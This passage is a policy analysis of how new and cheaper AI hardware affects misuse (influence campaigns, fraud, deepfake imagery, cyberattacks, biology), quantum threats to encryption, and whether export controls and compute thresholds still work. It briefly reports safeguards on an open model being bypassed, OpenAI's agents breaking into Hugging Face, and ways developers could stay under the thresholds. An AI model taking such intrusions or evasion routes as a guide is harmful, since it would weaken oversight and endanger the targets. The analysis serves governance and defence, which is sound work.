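The scarce resource in an influence campaign is distribution, meaning accounts that platforms don't remove and readers who pay attention. Generating the text takes little time on current hardware. At 100 tokens each, 65,000 posts come to 6.5 million tokens, which takes a 30-billion-parameter model about 4 × 10^17 operations. An H100 sustaining 40 percent of its peak speed would finish in 16 minutes. At a hundredth of that speed it would need 27 hours, and the original campaign lasted two weeks. A larger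 model may not help much either, since the persuasion study that Puri cites found diminishing returns to size. A count of posts isn't evidence that the Brexit accounts changed anyone's mind, though Puri writes that they are thought to have influenced the vote.

Fraud is limited more by information and access than by hardware, because a fraudster still needs to know whom to imitate, reach the victim and get the money out. The FBI reported losses of $2.9 billion to business email fraud in 2023, and in a McAfee survey a quarter of American adults had experienced an AI voice scam or knew someone who had. Investigators rarely disclose which model the criminals used, so these figures are weak evidence about the role of hardware. Speed matters most for live calls, where a long pause would give the caller away. Faster chips could shorten the pause, but Puri's results suggest that existing ones are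 often fast enough.

Making sexual imagery of people without their consent takes little computation or skill. DeepNude ran on a small image model and required no technical knowledge, and photographs of victims are often easy to find online. The ability to run models privately matters most here. A hosted service can refuse a request or close an account, but copies of DeepNude soon appeared elsewhere after its developers withdrew the code. Cheaper computation might make more difference to video, which needs many images per second. The harm grows when people share the material, so websites, app stores and the police can still act at that stage even when nobody controls the model.

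Cyberattacks depend much more on computation. Longer runs let a model try more approaches, and computers can check whether an attack worked. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) found that an open-weight model needed about $1,000 of computing to produce a working attack on a popular web browser. A tenfold fall in the cost of computing would bring that to $100, which many more people could afford.

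Repeated attempts also quickly raise the chance of success. If each attempt has a 30 percent chance, as Kimi K3.1 Pro had on AISI's small network, five independent attempts have an 83 percent chance of at least one success. But AISI's networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. In a real company, a failed attempt can alert the security team, and cheaper chips don't reduce that risk. Extra computation also can't fully replace a better model. In the 32-step attack, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled.

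Biological misuse requires materials, a laboratory and practical skill, so producing a million answers instead of a hundred would hardly help. It is more worrying that better hardware could support a more capable model, which might make up for some missing expertise, and let people run models privately, where no company would notice their questions. NIST found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models it used for comparison, and that users who run it themselves can get around its safeguards.

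Puri points out that someone with a digital design would still need a laboratory to make anything from it, so governments can protect the materials however chips change. Puri also warns that an attack of this kind might need little computation and still be catastrophic, so a small increase in what untrained people can do would matter more here than in fraud. AISI cautions against applying the lags in cyber skills to other abilities, so they can't show how large that increase is.

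### Whether defenders gain as much

Defenders can buy the same chips and use the same models as attackers, and in cybersecurity they often get the best models first. Anthropic gave selected defenders early access to Mythos Preview, and they used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Defenders effectively have until open models catch up with closed ones to fix the vulnerabilities they find.

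Open models help defenders too. When OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026, the company used the open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the article, replies that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can.

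AI that finds software vulnerabilities can help or harm an organisation, depending on how quickly it installs security fixes. A company that installs them within hours benefits when AI finds a vulnerability. One that takes months may be worse off, because attackers can study the published fix and exploit the weakness before the company installs it. Cheaper computation helps both attackers and defenders find vulnerabilities faster, but it does less to speed up a hospital that must test each update before installing it.

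New hardware could also strengthen defence directly. The World Economic Forum's *How engineering security into next-generation computing could enable a bold expansion* (2025) suggests that neuromorphic chips could check new code for vulnerabilities before deployment. That is possible, but conventional chips already do this work, so neuromorphic chips would help only if they used less energy.

Outside cybersecurity, defenders are less evenly matched with attackers. Software that detects a cloned voice might stop a fraud before the victim pays, but identifying a fake nude image does much less for the person in it, because the image can humiliate them even when everybody knows it is fake.

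Criminals who run a model on their own computer leave no rental payment records, and no outside owner can shut the machine down. This matters most for crimes that small models can already support, such as making illegal sexual imagery and simple fraud. Still, criminals already rent computers and use hosted models, which is a good reason not to treat each new gaming card as a turning point.

Memory prices could slow the spread of larger local models. The three companies that make most of the high-bandwidth memory in AI chips also supply memory for gaming cards and ordinary computers. If data centres keep buying as much as these companies can make, cards with much more memory may stay expensive. Higher prices wouldn't affect the cards people already own, though, and the models that fit on those cards keep improving.

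Of the emerging technologies, dense analog memory would probably change private use the most. If it let a small, low-power device hold a trillion weights, people could run models at home that now need a rack of GPUs. Analog chips have so far held only tens of millions of weights, so this is a long way off. Optical processors are more likely to appear first in data centres, where they would make model output cheaper but wouldn't make using models more private.

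### Quantum computers and encryption

*Emerging Computing Paradigms and Future Security Threats* (Dable-Heath, 2024), an analysis for the Alan Turing Institute, advised policymakers not to treat the use of most new kinds of computer in attacks as a pressing concern, with the key exception of quantum computing. Two years later, this still looks right, because attackers have little reason to use immature machines when ordinary GPUs work.

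Quantum computers threaten encryption, but they have little bearing on generated content because nobody has shown a quantum advantage on ordinary text or images. In RSA, a widely used encryption method, the public key contains the product of two very large prime numbers, and anyone who finds those primes can read the protected messages. For keys of the recommended size, the best published conventional methods would take far too long to find them. Shor's algorithm would find them exponentially faster on a large enough quantum computer.

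Estimates of how large a quantum computer must be to break RSA encryption have fallen. In 2019, Craig Gidney of Google and Martin Ekerå calculated that breaking a 2,048-bit key would take 20 million physical qubits. In 2025, Gidney lowered the estimate to under a million qubits running for less than a week. The newer design needs about 1,400 logical qubits, seven times as many as IBM plans for its Starling quantum computer in 2029.

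Attackers don't have to wait for the machine before they start. They can copy encrypted data now and decrypt it later. The cryptographer Michele Mosca expresses the risk as a simple inequality. Data are in danger if

years they must stay secret + years needed to upgrade > years until the machine exists

If a suitable machine were 15 years away, medical records that must stay private for 20 years would already be at risk, even if a hospital could upgrade its systems overnight.

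The remedy is post-quantum cryptography, encryption methods that run on ordinary computers and that researchers believe quantum computers can't break. NIST published its first three standards for these methods in August 2024. In March 2025 the NCSC advised organisations to identify which of their systems need upgrading by 2028, complete the most important upgrades by 2031 and finish the rest by 2035. DARPA's target for a useful quantum computer is 2033. Such a machine might not be able to break RSA, but the date is a good reason to start with systems that hold data that must stay secret for many years.

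Broken encryption could still make generated content harder to identify. Some cameras and editing programs attach a digital signature that shows where a picture came from. Many signature methods rely on mathematics that Shor's algorithm would also break, so an attacker with a large quantum computer could forge a signature for a fake picture made on an ordinary GPU.

AI on conventional chips may weaken some encryption sooner than quantum computers do. Martin reports that US officials have warned of recent discoveries, disclosed by AI companies, that affect the security of some current cryptographic systems. On 8 December 2026, Anthropic announced that it would block all customers from using Claude to work on breaking encryption. A company can enforce that rule on a model it hosts, but not on one people have already downloaded.

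## Would new hardware escape export controls and compute thresholds?

Nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, so governments also regulate the computation used to make one. European law counts the operations in a training run, and American export rules count the operations a chip can perform each second. Both counts suit digital chips, so a computer that works with spikes, light or random noise might fall outside them even if it could do the same job.

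### What the rules measure

Under the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOPs. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents (Ansari, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026). Training the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOPs, which is below the threshold, but training it on 24 trillion would have exceeded it. The European Commission can change the threshold, though no formula adjusts it automatically. The United States had a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations until the government revoked it in January 2025.

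American export rules apply to chips. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gives each chip a score called total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

A chip's total processing performance (TPP) is how many trillion operations it performs per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. A multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations, and if a chip handles several number formats, its highest score counts. Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 990 × 16 = 15,840. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) requires a licence to export to China any data-centre chip that scores 4,800 or more, and some lower-scoring chips with high performance for their area. An earlier version of the rule also depended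 on how fast chips exchange data, and Nvidia got around it by selling China chips with slower links.

In January 2026, BIS announced in the Federal Register (2026) that it would consider some chip exports to China case by case instead of presuming refusal. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and read its DRAM, the memory that usually holds a model's weights, at less than 6,500 GB per second. Nvidia's H200, an H100 with better memory, qualifies. The B200 exceeds both limits, with a TPP of 36,000 and a bandwidth of 8,000 GB per second. An independent American laboratory must also test the chips, and shipments to China can't exceed half of those to American customers.

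The other rule took effect on 19 November and covers rented computing. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere will use the chips to give companies headquartered in China more than 12 million TPP in total. That is about 760 H100s or 333 B200s. BIS (2026) says the aim is to stop companies from avoiding the chip limits by renting chips in other countries. The rule also formally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have created a worldwide licensing system.

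### Where the counts stop working

An older export limit already misses some new hardware because it counts only arithmetic on numbers of at least 64 bits. A processor that works only with much shorter numbers, such as IBM's NorthPole, would score zero, however well it runs a language model.

Analog chips could pose the same problem for today's measures. A floating-point operation is a calculation on numbers in a particular digital format, and a current flowing through a memory cell isn't one. The American chip entry also covers circuits with "digital processing units". An analog chip usually has some of these, but they do only a small part of its work. A regulator could still work out a sensible figure, because each pass through a 1,024-by-1,024 grid is equivalent to about a million multiplications and a million additions.

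Spiking chips are harder to score because much of their efficiency comes from skipping operations. Intel's headline speed for Hala Point works out to about 17 trillion 8-bit operations per second for each of its 1,152 chips, or a TPP of about 139. Counting only the connections the machine can process each second lowers the TPP to about 3. Both scores are far below the 4,800 threshold, but a much larger chip could be restricted under one count but not the other.

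Extropic's thermodynamic chip, Z1, should update its 269,568 random-bit circuits ten million times a second. If each update counts as one multiplication and one addition for each of 16 neighbours, Z1 does the equivalent of 86 trillion operations per second, nearly a tenth of an H100's 16-bit speed. Counting only digital arithmetic would put the figure near zero. The higher figure could also mislead, because those operations are useful only for running models designed for such a chip.

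Optical processors fit the formula better because they multiply matrices. Lightmatter's processor performs 65.5 trillion operations per second in a 16-bit format, which gives a TPP of about 1,050. Its operations can be counted, but it is too slow to reach the export limit.

The way optical chips are made leaves a bigger gap in export controls. Optical components are much larger than modern transistors, so older factories can make them. The American limit on performance per area counts only the parts of a chip built with advanced transistors, and a separate rule requires chip factories to presume that certain advanced chips need a licence. A mostly optical chip from an older production line could avoid both rules. But Lightmatter's package also contains 50 billion transistors, so a useful optical processor may still need fairly advanced electronics.

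Export controls do cover some optical and brain-inspired machines. Entry 4A004 applies to "neural computers" and "optical computers" of any speed. In August 2026 the United States included a version of this entry among its AI commodities, according to CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces American trade regulations. The definitions are narrow, though. A neural computer must be able to adjust its own connections in response to past data, which describes Loihi 2 better than NorthPole. An optical computer's logic must rely on directly coupled optical devices, so a processor that multiplies with light but leaves the other steps to electronics may not qualify.

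### China's optical chips

In June 2026, China opened a laboratory for photonic (optical) computing at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. *China opens photonic computing lab to bypass US chip curbs* (Stan, 2026) presents it as a route around American export controls. If Chinese factories could make optical accelerators without restricted equipment, limits on Nvidia's chips would matter much less.

The laboratory's director, Zou Weiwen, calls optical computing an important way to increase computing power, but says researchers must overcome fundamental scientific challenges before it reaches its theoretical performance (Jiang, 2026, *Facing US chip curbs, China launches photonics lab*). Most parts of the technology are unfinished, and the laboratory plans to work on chip architectures, optical components, ways to combine optics with silicon, and the algorithms that would make the chips useful.

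Shen Yichen, founder of the laboratory's commercial partner, Lightelligence, is more optimistic. In the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai takes the lead* (2026), Shen predicts that silicon photonic chips will grow from less than 3 percent of the chips in computing centres to over 30 percent within five years. Shen has a commercial interest in the forecast, which probably includes chips that only carry data. The company's main example of large-scale use is a cluster of 10,000 GPUs.

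Optical links could weaken export controls sooner than optical arithmetic, because they help many weaker chips work as one machine. *China supercharges AI with 100-fold faster optical chip breakthrough* (Zhang, 2026) describes a Peking University system that links ordinary programmable chips with light. Its developers report that it runs AI models across several chips over 100 times faster, with one-ninth of the usual computing resources. They used algorithms designed for the system, so the same gain is unlikely on a large cluster of GPUs. Still, limiting each chip's speed does little to restrict what a buyer can do by connecting more chips.

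So far, China has responded to the controls mostly by making its own conventional chips. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, an Epoch AI study by Cottier and Bye (2026), examines one of the country's largest AI sites. They used satellite images of the cooling equipment to estimate the site's power capacity, and Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips it contains. They estimate that its working capacity is equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90 percent interval of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre in the world.

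Horinger may not be China's largest site for long, as Cottier and Bye think two others may match or slightly exceed it. *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* (James, 2026) describes a report that Z.ai has built a one-gigawatt site using only Chinese chips and switched on part of it. If the chips delivered the same computing power per watt as Horinger, a full gigawatt of them would have roughly a quarter to a third of Colossus 2's computing capacity.

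In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to produce about 1/25 as much total computing power as Nvidia. This gap gives China a strong reason to develop alternatives, but they would have to supply a great deal of computing power to close it. China has plenty of electricity but too few good chips, so an optical chip that only saved energy would help much less than one that older factories could make by the million.

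A 7 percent share can still be enough to train a powerful model. If each H100-equivalent sustained 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, a training run at Horinger could reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in less than four days. Export controls can slow a country down and limit how many models it trains and runs, but at this scale they don't stop it from training a model that reaches the threshold.

### Whether brain-inspired chips need their own rules

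*Governance at the Edge of Architecture* (Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal, 2026) argues that new hardware would escape export controls and compute thresholds. It says compute thresholds don't work for neuromorphic systems because their operations don't correspond neatly to FLOPs. Its main evidence is IBM's claim that the NorthPole chip has a 72.7-fold efficiency advantage, which a FLOP count wouldn't reveal.

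NorthPole is a poor example of hardware that would escape these rules, because it does ordinary digital arithmetic. IBM's rack of 288 cards performs 115 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second, which gives each card a TPP of about 1,600. Saving energy doesn't change how many operations a model needs. The European threshold counts training operations, and IBM used NorthPole to run a model that was already trained. Kashif and colleagues also treat the American reporting threshold as still in force, but it no longer is.

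Their argument about learning is stronger. Some neuromorphic chips can change a model's weights while it is in use, which blurs the line between training and inference. A model that a regulator tested and found safe before release might learn something dangerous later. Inspectors would also struggle to copy or examine weights that keep changing inside the hardware. No large language model works this way on a neuromorphic chip today, but a much smaller model in a robot or medical device could raise the same problem.

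Kashif and colleagues propose that chips report

weight-change ratio = weights changed during a period ÷ total weights

A sudden rise in the ratio would be a useful warning that the system is learning or that someone has tampered with it. But a low ratio wouldn't prove that nothing important had changed, because a small adapter can considerably alter a language model's behaviour.

Ansari describes 20 ways to monitor AI chips, verify what their owners report or enforce limits on their use. The monitoring methods are designed for conventional accelerators, and some would work better than others on new hardware. Cloud companies' billing records would work for almost any rented machine. Software that recognises AI training from signs such as memory traffic was 95 percent accurate in one set of tests, but a chip that never moves its weights would have quite different memory traffic.

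Monitoring electricity would become less effective as machines became more efficient. Training BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, drew about 150 kilowatts on average. A machine ten times as efficient would draw 15 kilowatts, about as much as 20 H100s, and would be much easier to hide.

Another proposal is to build meters into the chips. In one design, 10,000 small security blocks of up to 40,000 transistors each would use about 0.5 percent of an H100's transistors. Optical and analog processors also need digital electronics, which could hold a meter, but it would have to count passes through an array instead of FLOPs. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop the meters and another four years for them to spread. Even if work had started when the paper appeared in April 2026, they would not be widespread until at least late 2031. Optical accelerators could be in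 data centres by then if the more optimistic forecasts are right, so it would make sense to account for them in the meter design now.

### What to measure instead

Regulators could test what a model can do, whatever hardware produced it. AISI already tests models before release, by agreement with developers. Testing addresses the danger directly and would have caught Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skills however Moonshot had trained it. But a model must exist before anyone can test it, and examiners may miss abilities that users later find. Export officials also can't apply these tests to chips, which are exported without models. Compute thresholds are most useful for deciding in advance which models to test.

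Energy limits would have the wrong effect because they would allow more computation on more efficient hardware. Each H100 draws 700 watts and performs 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, so a run of 10^25 FLOPs uses about 4.9 gigawatt-hours, not counting cooling. If the law set the limit at that amount of energy, a machine ten times as efficient could do 10^26 FLOPs without exceeding it. Kashif and colleagues suggest making manufacturers publish the energy their chips use for each output. That would help buyers compare chips, but regulators couldn't use the figures to identify dangerous models.

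The most practical replacement is equivalent conventional computation, the number of operations a digital chip would need for the same job. For a language model trained on optical or analog hardware, the usual formula, 6 × parameters × tokens, still works because it does not depend on the hardware. Epoch AI uses a similar idea when it converts Huawei's chips into H100 equivalents.

How fast a chip runs relative to an H100 depends on the workload. One NorthPole card has a tenth of an H100's total processing performance (TPP), the measure used in US export controls. In IBM's test of a 3-billion-parameter model, each card produced 1,772 tokens per second, 4.4 times as many as an H100 serving one user but only about half as many as an H100 serving 16. A regulator relying on such tests would need to choose several standard workloads and apply the highest result, much as TPP already uses the number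 format that gives a chip its highest score.

Equivalent computation, the number of operations a conventional computer would need for the same task, would give absurd results for quantum computers. The Frontier supercomputer would need an estimated 1,200 years to reproduce IBM's 78-qubit random-circuit experiment. At about 10^18 operations per second, that is roughly 4 × 10^28 operations, thousands of times the EU threshold, yet the experiment produces only a list of mostly random strings. Quantum computers need separate rules based on what they can do, such as break encryption.

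### Conventional chips will strain the rules first

No unconventional chip has trained a frontier model, and IBM's own researchers consider analog memory unsuitable for training. For now, a developer who wanted to avoid the thresholds would have easier options than new hardware. Ansari points out that the EU, the UK and the United States all rely on the figures developers report, with no independent technical check. Developers can also split training among several providers, or use distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's output.

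Ordinary progress also makes a fixed threshold less useful. If price-performance keeps improving by 49 percent a year, the cost of 10^25 FLOPs will fall tenfold in less than six years. Smaller models are improving even faster. Training a model with a tenth of the weights on the same number of tokens takes a tenth of the computation, so if a model that small matched an older one that took 10^25 FLOPs, it could stay well below the threshold. The largest training runs also keep growing. Ansari cites a proposal to raise the threshold to 10^26, but at a growth rate of 5 times a year, the largest runs would match that tenfold increase in about 17 months.

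The training threshold also excludes the computation used to run a finished model, so it misses any ability gained from longer reasoning or more attempts.

Export rules have similar gaps for conventional chips. Groq's chips read their on-chip memory at 80 TB per second, 12 times the January bandwidth limit, but that limit counts only DRAM. Taalas's chip produces 17,000 tokens per second for one user from a model with 8 billion weights of 3 or 6 bits. That takes about 270 trillion operations per second, which suggests a TPP of roughly 800 to 1,600, though its peak could be higher with more users. A chip can therefore generate text very quickly with a TPP well below 4,800.

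These gaps are a good reason to revise the rules soon, and lawmakers could cover unconventional hardware in the same revision. They could define training computation by the model's equivalent operations and add a test of text-generation speed to the export limits. Separate rules for each new type of chip can wait for clearer signs of need:

- A developer trains a language model on analog, optical or thermodynamic hardware, and it performs as well as conventional models that took around 10^24 FLOPs. That would leave time to act before such hardware reached the European threshold.
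- A chip that needs no export licence runs a large open-weight model as fast and as cheaply as a restricted one, in an independent test of the whole system.
- Chinese factories make optical or analog processors in large numbers on older production lines, and data centres use them for arithmetic as well as for links.
- A model that learns while in use gains a dangerous ability that it lacked when regulators tested it.
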